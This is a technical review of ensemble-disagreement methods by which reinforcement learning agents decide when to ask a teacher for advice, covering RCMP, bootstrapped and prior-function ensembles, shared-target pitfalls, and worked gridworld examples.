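# Ensemble Disagreement as a Signal for When Reinforcement Learning Agents Should Ask for Advice

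## Why a learning agent would ask for advice, and how it could decide when

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Trial and error is slow, and on a physical robot it can cause damage. The agent can instead ask for help from a person or another program that already knows the task reasonably well, but giving help usually takes time or other resources, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. One family of rules uses ensemble disagreement. The agent keeps several estimates of how good each action is and asks for help in situations where those estimates differ widely.

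### States, rewards and value estimates

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) uses a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time, which is a simple example of these parts. The state is the square the agent is on, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of +1 and falling into a hole earns −1. Either event ends the episode, which is one run of the task. The agent normally moves in the direction it chooses, but on a square directly beside a hole it has a 25% chance of falling in, whichever action it takes.

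Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by a tenth. The agent's value estimate, or Q-value, written Q(*s*, *a*), is its prediction of the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines the true value as the expected discounted reward of taking that action and choosing optimally from then on.

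Suppose the goal lies two squares to the agent's right, with a hole directly below the square in between. The straight route takes two moves. The second starts beside the hole and ends in a reward of +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Discounting this by 0.9 for one step gives moving right a true value of 0.45. A detour through the row above takes four moves and passes no hole, so moving up has a true value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. An agent that knew both values would take the detour.

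The agent does not know these values at the start. On a small board, it can keep a table with one entry per state and action and correct the entries as rewards come in. The standard method of this type is Q-learning. According to the survey, its entries are guaranteed to converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably. This holds however the agent otherwise chooses its actions.

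Tables become impractical when states are as numerous as the possible screens of a video game. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and puts out one value estimate per action. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure. After each step the agent stores the state, the action, the reward *r* and the next state *s*′ in a replay memory. At intervals it draws a small batch of these records and computes a target for each:

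target = *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next state. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the target and the current estimate Q(*s*, *a*). Many versions compute the target with a copy of the network that they update only occasionally, which keeps the target from shifting at every training step.

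Suppose the agent in the example has moved up, for a reward of 0. Its estimate for that move was 0.2, and its highest estimate for a move from the new square is 0.6. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so training pushes the 0.2 towards 0.54, although the true value is 0.729. Because a target depends partly on other estimates, an error on one square can spread to its neighbours until real rewards correct it.

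### Asking a teacher

In action advising, a teacher tells a learning agent, the student, which action to take in its current state. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) set out the form that most later work adopted, in which a teacher with a fixed policy (a rule that picks an action for each state) watches a student learn the same task and may advise it on at most *n* steps. The student takes the suggested action and learns from the outcome as it would on any other step. This suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the agent's own policy would not have picked. The teacher and student only need to share a set of actions. They may perceive the environment differently and use different learning algorithms, and the teacher may be a person.

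The cap *n* is the advice budget. Torrey and Taylor justify it on the grounds that human participants have limited patience and attention and that communication uses resources. They add that a teacher very different from its student could hinder learning by advising too much. Human teachers also make mistakes. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) modelled tired or distracted people with an artificial teacher that offered advice 5% or 1% of the time and, in the harsher settings, was right half the time. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof) represented the scarcity of advice by penalizing the agent for asking instead of setting a fixed budget.

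*Agents Teaching Agents*, a survey by Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020), separates teacher-driven methods, in which the teacher watches and decides when to step in, from learner-driven ones, in which the student asks for advice. Disagreement among the student's estimates is a natural signal for learner-driven methods, because the teacher normally can't see those estimates.

The survey counts as instruction only what reaches the learner during training, when the agent asks for advice in order to learn faster. An unnecessary question uses up part of the budget, while a missed one means some extra trial and error. After training, the agent asks in order to avoid mistakes. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) study a robot that works mostly alone but can call on an expert. It makes errors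 if it asks too rarely and overloads the expert if it asks too often. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that has learned a proxy goal, which matched the real goal throughout training but differs from it in deployment. If such an agent doesn't ask when it should, it may fail outright, with no later training to correct the problem. A rule for asking that works well in training therefore may not suit deployment.

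### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure of an outcome because it lacks experience (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome depends on chance in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty). More data can remove only epistemic uncertainty.

The gridworld contains both kinds of uncertainty. On the square between the hole and the goal, a move towards the goal ends in +1 or −1 with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The standard deviation of that outcome is about 0.87, even after a thousand visits, because the chance of slipping is built into the board. This is aleatoric uncertainty. The agent can learn the average outcome, which is 0.5. If it estimates the average from independent tries, the typical error is 0.87 divided by the square root of the number of tries, or about 0.43 after four tries and 0.09 after a hundred. This error is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with experience.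 A more extreme example is a corner of the board that the agent has never entered, where its value estimates are whatever the network happened to produce at the start.

For an agent in training, a question is worth asking only if the uncertainty comes from inexperience rather than chance. A teacher can show the agent the way through the unvisited corner but can't make the square beside the hole less slippery, and an agent that already knows the best move there gains nothing from hearing it again. If its signal for asking responded to chance, the agent would keep asking about the same risky squares until its advice budget ran out. The distinction is less clear-cut after training, when handing a risky moment to an expert may be sensible even if the agent has nothing left to learn about it. Singi and colleagues measure a robot's confidence by the variance of the return, the total reward the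 robot collects, and chance alone can make that variance large.

### Simpler rules for timing advice

Disagreement should be compared with rules that need no ensemble. The simplest is early advising, in which the student receives advice on its first *n* steps. Torrey and Taylor used it as their baseline, reasoning that students gain most from advice when they know least. The rule does not depend on which state the student is in. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, point out that it uses up the advice budget quickly and in a limited part of the state space. A student that follows good advice from the first step sees mainly the squares along the teacher's route. Their alternative was to advise on every *m*th step, which spreads the same budget over *nm* steps. Random advising, which Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues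 included as a baseline, also spreads the advice out. Neither fixed-interval nor random advising depends on how much is at stake in a state or what the student has learned about it.

Importance advising considers the stakes. The teacher computes the gap between its best and worst action,

I(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*),

and advises only where the gap reaches a threshold. In the example the best move is up, at 0.729, and the worst is down, onto another square beside the hole, at about 0.22, so the gap is about 0.51. In open space a wrong move costs two extra steps, and the gap cannot exceed 0.19. Taylor and colleagues note that the range discards information, because one disastrous action among several good ones can give the same figure as an even spread, and they tried the variance and the mean absolute deviation of the action values as replacements.

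All of these versions use the teacher's knowledge and ignore the student's. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues object that the teacher may give advice in states the student has mastered while missing states that are new to it, and that the teacher has to observe every step. Torrey and Taylor's "mistake correcting" variant reduces the wasted advice by withholding it when the student already intends the right action, but the student must then announce each action in advance. Constant observation is demanding for a human teacher, so in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues counted the states a teacher had to inspect as a burden separate from the advice itself.

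Visit counts let a student's experience determine how often it asks for advice. In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, da Silva, Glatt and Costa use a rule in which an agent that has visited a state *n* times asks with probability (1 + *v*) raised to the power −√*n*, where *v* is a scaling constant. With *v* = 1, the agent always asks on a first encounter, asks one time in four after four visits, and one time in sixteen after sixteen. They call the count a "very coarse" guide to the quality of a policy, since many things besides repetition affect how fast an agent learns. Visit counts also ignore similarities between states. In *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a rescue robot that observes the eight cells around it. If one cell changes, the robot is in a different state,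 and under rules that require an exact match, it can no longer use its experience of the old state to advise another robot. Exact repeats may be very rare when states are camera images or game screens.

Novelty rules replace the visit count with a graded measure of how unfamiliar a state is. Amir and colleagues tested one in which the student asks for advice when the current state is far, in geometric distance, from the nearest state it has visited. İlhan and colleagues used Random Network Distillation, which adds two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on the states from which the agent trains. The mismatch between their outputs shrinks on states like those the agent has seen often and stays larger on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as a visit count in large state spaces. But the mismatch measures only familiarity,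 not anything about reward, so it is high on a new square where every move is harmless and low on a much-visited square beside a hole, even if the agent's value estimates there are still badly wrong.

### From the apprentice to the committee

The idea that a learner should use its own value estimates to decide when to ask goes back at least to Clouse's (1996) doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. According to Amir and colleagues, Clouse had the learner ask when its action values were close together, reasoning that a learner that rates its options about equally does not know which to take. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa report that Clouse used an automated teacher of moderate skill and found that too much advice could hamper the learner.

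Torrey and Taylor later computed the same gap from the teacher's estimates, but it is hard to interpret when it comes from a student's. A small gap may mean that the student has not yet learned to tell the actions apart, or that it has correctly learned that the choice hardly matters. Amir and colleagues tested two rules in the game Pac-Man. Under one, the student asked for advice when its gap fell below 30, and under the other, when it rose above 50. Both readings are defensible because a single set of estimates gives only a best guess for each action, without indicating how much that guess might change with more experience.

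Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, already had a way to get that indication. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky studied a learner that chooses which examples a teacher should label. They trained a committee of an even number of "students" on the same examples, drawing each student at random from all the rules that fit those examples. They then asked the teacher to label an input that half the committee classified one way and half the other.

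The simplest example Seung and colleagues give is the game of high-low. The teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner names numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. The answers confine the secret to an interval. As the interval shrinks, more of the questions chosen at random fall outside it and give no information. Once it is a hundredth of the range, a random question yields 0.007 bits on average, whereas a question that halves the interval yields a full bit. Each committee member's guess is drawn at random from the interval, so a number that splits the committee evenly tends to lie near the middle, and the larger the committee, the closer the question comes to an exact halving. Seung and colleagues calculated that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions chosen this way, but follows a much slower power law when questions are random. They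 found the same contrast for the perceptron, a simple classifier, but left open whether it holds for learning systems in general.

An agent on a gridworld faces a harder problem than the players of high-low. Seung and colleagues assumed that some student could match the teacher perfectly and that the teacher's labels contained no noise, but an agent's rewards may depend on chance. A label also settles the committee's disagreement directly, whereas a teacher in action advising names an action without giving its value, so the agent must still take the action and observe the result. The agent can ask only about the state it is in. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues applied the committee idea to action advising by putting several value estimators on one network and having the agent ask for advice whenever their variance was high. They wrote that the benefit depends on the uncertainty estimate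 being accurate.

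## The basic method: several value heads, their variance and a fixed cutoff

Da Silva and colleagues named their method Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP). It adds output layers to the agent's network and one test before each action. Later researchers have reused its formula and compared other methods with RCMP.

### The loop

At every step the agent observes its state and computes a single disagreement value for it. If that value is above a fixed cutoff and the teacher is available, the agent asks for advice and takes the action the teacher names. Otherwise it acts as it would without a teacher, including the occasional random move to explore. In either case it observes the reward and the next state and updates its value estimates by its usual learning rule.

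In the experiments, the teacher was available until the advice budget ran out. In other settings, availability could depend on whether a person is present or whether two robots are close enough to communicate. Da Silva and colleagues assume only that the teacher does significantly better than acting at random.

The agent learns from the outcomes of advised actions instead of imitating the teacher, so it can outperform the teacher. It may also be slow to learn from good advice, because each suggestion adds only one record of experience. The authors proposed future work on a training loss that would move the agent towards the advised behaviour more quickly.

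### Turning several estimates into one number

In place of a DQN's single output layer, RCMP uses *h* output layers, or heads, which all receive the same features from the shared layers below. Head *i* produces its own estimate Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) for each action, and the agent bases its own choices on the average over heads. The disagreement in state *s* is

μ(*s*) = (1/|A|) Σₐ var(Q₁(*s*, *a*), …, Q*ₕ*(*s*, *a*)),

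where |A| is the number of actions. For each action, the agent takes the variance of the heads' estimates, and it then averages these variances over the actions.

Take the square from the earlier example, where moving up begins the safe detour and moving right leads past the hole. Suppose there are three heads and, to keep the arithmetic short, only these two actions:

| | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|
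| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Head 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For moving up, the heads differ from their mean by 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1. The squares of these differences are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.01, and their average, 0.14, is the variance. The same calculation for moving right gives 0.02. The disagreement is the average of the two variances, 0.08. This is below the paper's gridworld cutoff of 0.11, so the agent does not ask for advice. It moves up, the action with the higher mean, although head 2 gives moving right a higher value. If head 2 had given moving up a value of −0.3, the variance for that action would be 0.26 and the disagreement 0.14, so the agent would ask.

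This calculation divides the sum of squares by the number of heads. Many statistics programs divide by one less than that number, which would raise the first result from 0.08 to 0.12 and make the agent ask for advice. With five heads, the second method still gives a variance 25% higher, so anyone who reuses a published cutoff needs to know which divisor it was based on.

The cutoff also depends on the size of the rewards, because variance scales with their square. A variance of 0.11 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33, on a board where an episode earns between −1 and +1. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred without changing how much the agent has learned.

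### Training the heads

The design comes from Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), who used the heads for exploration in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. Their agent picked one head at random for each episode and followed it throughout, so that it tried one consistent guess about the task at a time. RCMP's agent instead acts on the average of the heads' estimates and uses their spread to decide when to ask for advice. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also puts several heads on a shared network, but each head predicts a whole distribution of returns.

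Each head has its own loss, the squared difference between its estimate and a target that it helps to compute:

L*ᵢ* = average of (*r* + γ max Q*ᵢ*(*s*′, *a*′) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*))²

Suppose the agent moves up for a reward of 0, and the three heads' highest estimates for the new square are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same move trains the heads towards different targets of 0.72, 0.09 and 0.54. When the agent reaches the goal, there is no next state to estimate, so every head's target is +1. Da Silva and colleagues expect the heads' estimates to differ at first, because the heads start with random weights and the agent explores randomly, and to converge as they all approach the true values.

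Heads that train on identical data may converge too soon. To counter this, RCMP has an optional step that draws a 0 or a 1, with a fixed probability, for each head and each record in a training batch. A 0 leaves that record out of that head's loss. Osband and colleagues stored similar values in the replay memory, so a head that missed a record never trained on it, whereas RCMP draws new values for every batch. On Atari video games, Osband and colleagues found that their agent performed about equally well whatever the probability, so they let every head train on all the data. They measured game scores, so their result does not establish that the spread between heads was equally informative.

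RCMP also works with actor-critic agents, which learn a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate V(*s*) of how much reward to expect from a state (the critic). Only the critic gets several heads. At every step, all the heads learn to predict the same target, the discounted return that the agent actually went on to collect in the episode, and the actor trains on the heads' average. The disagreement is the variance of the *h* state values, with no averaging over actions. This variance is also less informative about which action to take, since the heads may agree on a state's value while the policy still spreads its probability over several actions.

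### Two heads against a hundred

On the gridworld, Da Silva and colleagues varied the number of heads and plotted the average disagreement in each training episode, over 200 repetitions. Disagreement started high and fell with training for every number of heads they tried. The curve was smooth with a hundred heads, but with two it jumped at around 120 and 200 episodes, which they attribute to the agent meeting new situations.

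Sampling error would explain part of this difference. If the heads' estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution, the typical error of their variance would be about 140% of the true variance with two heads, 71% with five and 14% with a hundred. Heads on a shared network are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a single variance estimate from a few heads is rough. With a fixed cutoff, the agent uses each such estimate to decide whether to ask for advice.

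More heads mean more weights to train. The gridworld network had 25 units in its last shared layer and four actions, so a single-layer head adds 104 weights, or 520 for five heads and 10,400 for a hundred. Both of the paper's main experiments used five heads. Osband and colleagues, who used multiple heads for exploration, found that a small number gave most of the benefit on the game Breakout. They used ten, which took roughly 20% longer to run than a plain DQN.

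### Gridworld: a tie on less advice

The first main experiment used the board with holes, a DQN student and a teacher that followed the optimal policy. The student trained for 1,000 episodes and could receive advice for at most 700 steps. After every 10 training episodes, Da Silva and colleagues switched off learning and exploration and tested the student for 10 episodes. They ran the experiment 200 times and compared RCMP with no advice, random advising and importance advising.

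RCMP earned more reward than random advising and no advice, and tied with importance advising. It used the least advice of the three advised methods. The authors report that the agent stopped asking after around 200 learning steps because its disagreement no longer reached the cutoff. The other two methods used the full budget. Agents without advice had not caught up after 1,000 episodes. The paper's closing summary lists importance advising among the methods that RCMP outperformed in both domains, but on the gridworld RCMP's only advantage over importance advising was that it used less advice.

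Unlike in the basic loop, once disagreement exceeded the cutoff, the teacher advised the agent until the end of the episode. A single high reading therefore triggered a demonstration of the rest of the route, including squares where the heads may have agreed. The result supports using disagreement to start such demonstrations more directly than using it to pick out individual states.

### Pong: a lead with wide margins

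The second experiment used the Atari game Pong, in which the agent sees only screen images and moves a paddle to hit a ball past an opponent. Each goal is worth +1 to the side that scores and −1 to the other. The student was an actor-critic agent (A3C, which trains several copies of itself in parallel), and the teacher was another A3C agent, trained until it scored +21 in an episode. The variance cutoff was 0.1. Training lasted 3 million steps, with one test episode after every 30,000. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report an advice budget of 10,000 steps, or a third of one percent of training, in *Providing Uncertainty-Based Advice for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), a two-page companion paper.

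The RCMP agent again asked for advice only during a short period early in training and left part of its budget unspent. It began to do better than an agent without advice after about 1 million steps and, according to Da Silva and colleagues, outperformed all the other methods from roughly 1.5 million steps onwards. They attribute the delay to the game, in which an agent has to learn a whole sequence of actions before its score improves. Random and importance advising also beat no advice, but they used more advice than RCMP and scored lower.

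This lead rests on 20 runs, and the shaded bands around the average scores are 60% confidence intervals. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard formula for such bands, which extend *t*σ/√*n* on either side of the average. Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, *n* is the number of runs and *t* depends on the confidence level. For 20 runs, *t* is about 0.86 at 60% and 2.09 at 95%, so 95% bands would be about 2.4 times as wide. If two methods vary equally between runs and their 60% bands just fail to touch, their averages differ by about 1.2 standard errors of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. The gridworld result is firmer because it rests on 200 runs and uses 90% bands.

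Results on Pong also do little to predict results on other games. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, found that an algorithm's Pong score had almost no power to predict its median score across the standard set of 57 Atari games, most likely because most algorithms easily reach Pong's low maximum score. RCMP's advantage was faster learning, which a cap on the final score affects less, but one game cannot show whether that advantage extends to other games.

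### What two tasks leave open

Neither experiment included early advising, in which a student would have received the same number of advised steps as RCMP's agents, but from the first step onwards. This omission is important because RCMP also asked mainly at the start. Its agents may have gained from the particular states in which they asked, or simply from getting help while they knew little, and early advising would have helped to separate these explanations.

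Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) later ran both methods five times on each of eight tasks in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compared the area under the learning curve, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final score. RCMP and early advising were almost level on Pong (0.49 and 0.50). RCMP scored higher on the driving game Enduro (0.56 against 0.48) and much lower on a different gridworld (0.27 against 0.85). The comparison is imperfect because RCMP's network had a different output layer from the others. Even so, the results vary too much across tasks for results from two tasks to establish how well RCMP works in general.

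Another problem is that the cutoff may need to be tuned for each task. Da Silva and colleagues chose 0.11 and 0.1 in advance. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same formula to ensembles of separate networks on four simulated control tasks, and his cutoffs differed by a factor of up to 320. He used 0.05 for swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), 0.3 for balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), 0.7 for driving an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car) and 16 for landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Nuttall calls the need for such tuning a significant limitation of RCMP. One way to avoid it is to compute the cutoff from the agent's own recent disagreement values.

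His agents also asked for advice at different times from RCMP's. On Cartpole, the ensemble made almost no requests in the first 30 episodes and then more than 800 in the next 20. On Acrobot, it began asking only after episode 50. This is probably because the agent receives a reward or penalty on every step in these tasks, so the true values are large, while newly initialized networks output values near zero. The members therefore agree closely at first, before they have learned anything, and their estimates spread out as they grow. The agents also didn't reliably stop asking on their own. On Acrobot, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, the ensemble eventually used its entire budget of 2,000 steps.

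An agent may stop asking before it has learned everything the teacher could show it. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) consider a teacher who is absent at the start of training. By the time the teacher arrives, the student may have settled on a mediocre policy, with little disagreement left in the states it knows, and so it won't ask for advice. They also note that replay memory causes a delay. A new experience affects the estimates only after the agent has drawn it for training enough times, so the agent may keep asking about a situation for which it has already stored good advice.

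## How estimators come to disagree, and how their errors become shared

If all the members of an ensemble started from the same weights and trained on the same records, in the same order and with the same targets, they would stay identical, and their disagreement would be zero however little they had learned. Designers usually make members differ by giving them different random starting weights, different training data, separate targets, or fixed random functions added to their outputs. The size of the disagreement often depends as much on these choices as on the agent's experience.

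### Random starting weights

Training pulls every member towards the targets for states in the replay memory, but members can still differ elsewhere. Suppose each member's estimate is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ describe the state, and *x*₂ is 0 in every state the agent has visited. Then *w*₂ has no effect on any training error, so training never changes it. All members learn the same *w*₁ but keep their own initial *w*₂. In a new state with *x*₂ = 1, their estimates differ by as much as their initial values of *w*₂.

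The members therefore agree on familiar states and differ on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can signal when to ask for advice, but its size is arbitrary. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved this for linear models with more weights than data points. The variance between members at a new input is proportional to α², where α is the standard deviation of the initial weights. The correct uncertainty has the same form, but with the spread of plausible true weights in place of α. Doubling α quadruples the variance even when the training data are the same, so a cutoff tuned for one initialization may not suit another.

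Osband and colleagues relied on random starting weights to keep the heads of Bootstrapped DQN different from one another. This worked in their experiments, but they warned that it would not work in all situations.

### Different data for each member

The bootstrap is a standard statistical method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data collected. It repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the results vary. Bootstrapped DQN approximates this with masks, the stored zeros and ones that determine which heads train on which records.

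Suppose the agent has moved towards the goal four times from the square beside the hole and received +1, +1, +1 and −1. Members that train on all four records converge to the average, 0.5. If the masks leave one member with two successes and another with one success and the failure, their estimates are 1 and 0. The gap reflects how little evidence four tries provide.

The size of these gaps depends on *p*, the probability of keeping a record. When each member averages its share of *n* noisy records, the members' estimates have a variance of roughly (1 − *p*)/*p* times σ²/*n*, where σ²/*n* is the error variance of the full average. At *p* = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the spread matches the average's error. The factor falls to one ninth at *p* = 0.9 and to zero at *p* = 1. After a hundred tries beside the hole, masks with *p* = 0.5 would give the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.09, equal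 to the typical error calculated earlier.

This only works if the masks are permanent, as in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), which studies an agent that requests demonstrations. RCMP's masks change with every batch, so each head eventually trains on all the records and the masks add only temporary variation.

Osband and colleagues found masks essential for fitting a curve to noisy data, and suggested several reasons why their Atari agents did equally well without them. Atari games are deterministic, so repeating a move can't give conflicting evidence. The heads also had separate targets and different starting weights. A DQN also changes its policy so slowly that its memory fills with near-duplicates, and a head that misses one record probably trains on a similar one. The argument from determinism does not apply to the gridworld, where the squares beside holes are slippery.

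### Fixed prior functions

Masks that give each member a different subset of the data can make the members disagree only if the records differ. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in a task where the agent has never received a reward, every subset contains only zero rewards. The members may then all learn to predict zero everywhere, and so agree even about states the agent has never visited.

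Their remedy is to give each member a second network, the prior function, whose random weights never change. The member's estimate is the sum of the two networks' outputs:

Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) = *fᵢ*(*s*, *a*) + *pᵢ*(*s*, *a*)

Training adjusts only *fᵢ*, so that the sum fits the targets. Suppose that on a visited square with a target of 0, two members have prior values of 0.4 and −0.3. Their trainable networks learn to output −0.4 and 0.3, so both members predict 0. On an unvisited square, the networks have not been trained to cancel the priors, so the members will usually disagree. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that a version of this procedure draws each member from the exact Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution over weights that follows from the prior beliefs and the data. They have no such proof for deep networks.

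In one test of prior functions as an aid to exploration, the agent descends a grid of *N* rows and earns the reward only if it moves right at every step, each of which carries a small penalty. The grids had 5 to 60 rows and the ensembles had 20 members. Only the ensemble with prior functions performed well on large grids. A similar method, which pulls each member's weights back towards their starting values, helped little. On a harder version of the pole-balancing task, in which the pole starts out hanging down, only the agent with prior functions ever earned a positive reward. The results suggest that the priors kept members different in states the agent had not visited, but the experiments did not test whether the size of the disagreement matched the size of the error.

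Prior functions do not always preserve disagreement where data is missing. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to clusters of data points with gaps between them. Inside the gaps, disagreement disappeared both in a plain ensemble of ten networks and in a version with conventional random priors. The conventional priors were nearly straight lines over this range, so the data on either side of a gap largely determined the predictions inside it. With priors built from random waves, the networks continued to disagree, and their disagreement grew with distance from the data.

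The other drawback is that the prior appears in both the estimate and the target, so the trainable network in effect learns from a reward of *r* + γ*p*(*s*′, *a*′) − *p*(*s*, *a*). Suppose the real reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the prior is 0.5 for the current action and −0.4 for the next. The effective reward is then −0.86. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the noise this adds to the reward destabilized learning. Their use of separate networks and losses for the reward and the uncertainty improved both the value estimates and the uncertainty estimates on a pole-balancing task.

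### How targets carry disagreement backwards

A target includes an estimate of the next state's value, so disagreement about one state can spread to the state before it. Suppose the members' estimates for the last state in a deterministic chain have variance *v*. If each member computes its own target, member *i* learns the value *r* + γQ*ᵢ*(*s*′) for the state before. The reward *r* is the same for all members, so the variance of their estimates there is γ²*v*. Each further step back multiplies the variance by γ² again, so *n* steps before the last state it is γ²ⁿ*v*.

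With *v* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the variance is 0.81 one step back, 0.35 five steps back and 0.12 ten steps back. An agent with a cutoff of 0.11 would start asking ten steps before the uncertain state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the variance ten steps back would still be 0.82. An agent that relies on disagreement between value estimates can therefore ask for advice on a familiar square if the route ahead leads somewhere unfamiliar. A novelty measure such as Random Network Distillation would be low on that square.

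A shared target removes this effect. The three heads in the earlier example had separate targets of 0.72, 0.09 and 0.54. If all three trained towards the average, 0.45, their disagreement would be zero once they fit it, whether the true value was 0.45, 0 or 1. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a related result about methods that learn a mean and a variance for each value. If such a method minimizes the squared difference from an independent random target, it learns the target's mean and a variance of zero.

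*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) examines the effects of shared training targets in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed data set and can't test its estimates by acting. Such agents often use a pessimistic estimate, the mean of the ensemble members' estimates minus their standard deviation, to avoid actions the data barely cover. Many methods also train every member towards one shared target that already includes this subtraction.

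For very wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the total amount that each approach subtracts. It depends on the members' local disagreements, which come from their starting weights, and on factors describing how the network generalizes between states, some of which may be negative. Suppose the local disagreements are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, and the factors are 1 and −0.6. With separate targets, each member adds its own weighted deviations first, and the standard deviation of the sum is √(0.1² + 0.6² × 0.3²), or about 0.21. With a shared target, the standard deviations are weighted and added directly, giving 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.08. Subtracting a negative number raises the estimate, so an agent meant to be pessimistic becomes optimistic. This happened for at least one state and action in 221 of 1,000 simulated data sets.

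In experiments, agents with shared pessimistic targets failed completely at guiding a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, whether the ensemble had 4 members or 64. Agents with separate targets, whose code differed by only two lines, beat the best earlier results. On simpler walking and running tasks, one type of shared target did as well as separate targets with 4 members, but with 64 it got worse on 7 of 12 data sets. These experiments measured how disagreement affects a policy, not requests for advice, but the derivation applies to both. With a shared target, only the local disagreement remains, so an agent that used it to decide when to ask would react to an unfamiliar action but not to a familiar action that leads to an unfamiliar place.

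Researchers still train estimators on shared targets and treat the spread of their estimates as uncertainty. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, describe their estimators as independently trained, but their algorithm updates all of them towards one target. Their method raised average scores by about 18% on two standard control algorithms, so the spread was useful for moderating targets, but this does not establish that it measures error. *UACER* (2025) also trains its estimators on a common target and tries to keep them different by varying their initial weights and architectures.

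Disagreement is not a direct measure of error, even when each ensemble member learns from its own targets. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) derives the variance of such an ensemble when it learns the value of a fixed policy, assuming infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on the same data. The variance depends on which transitions are in the data, the discount factor and the network design. The rewards affect only the mean, so in this idealized case, replacing every reward in the data with a wrong one would leave the disagreement unchanged.

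### Separate networks or heads on a shared one

Putting heads on a shared network saves computation because most of it happens only once, but Osband and colleagues acknowledged that it also reduces diversity. The shared layers turn a state into a list of features, which is the only input each head receives. If the layers give a safe square and a square beside a hole the same features, each head must give both squares the same value. The heads may all settle on a value between the two correct ones, with no disagreement to reveal the mistake. Separate networks can make the same mistake, but each would have to make it independently.

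Ghasemipour and colleagues measured the cost as training speed relative to a single network:

| Members | Separate networks | Heads on a shared network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

With 64 members, separate networks trained about eight times more slowly than heads. But they performed much better on the mazes, where heads and two other low-compute designs failed under most settings. On one of the large mazes, 64 separate networks scored 72.6 and four scored 46.8, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier method. On the simpler walking and running tasks, the low-compute designs were competitive, and going from 4 to 64 members made no noticeable difference.

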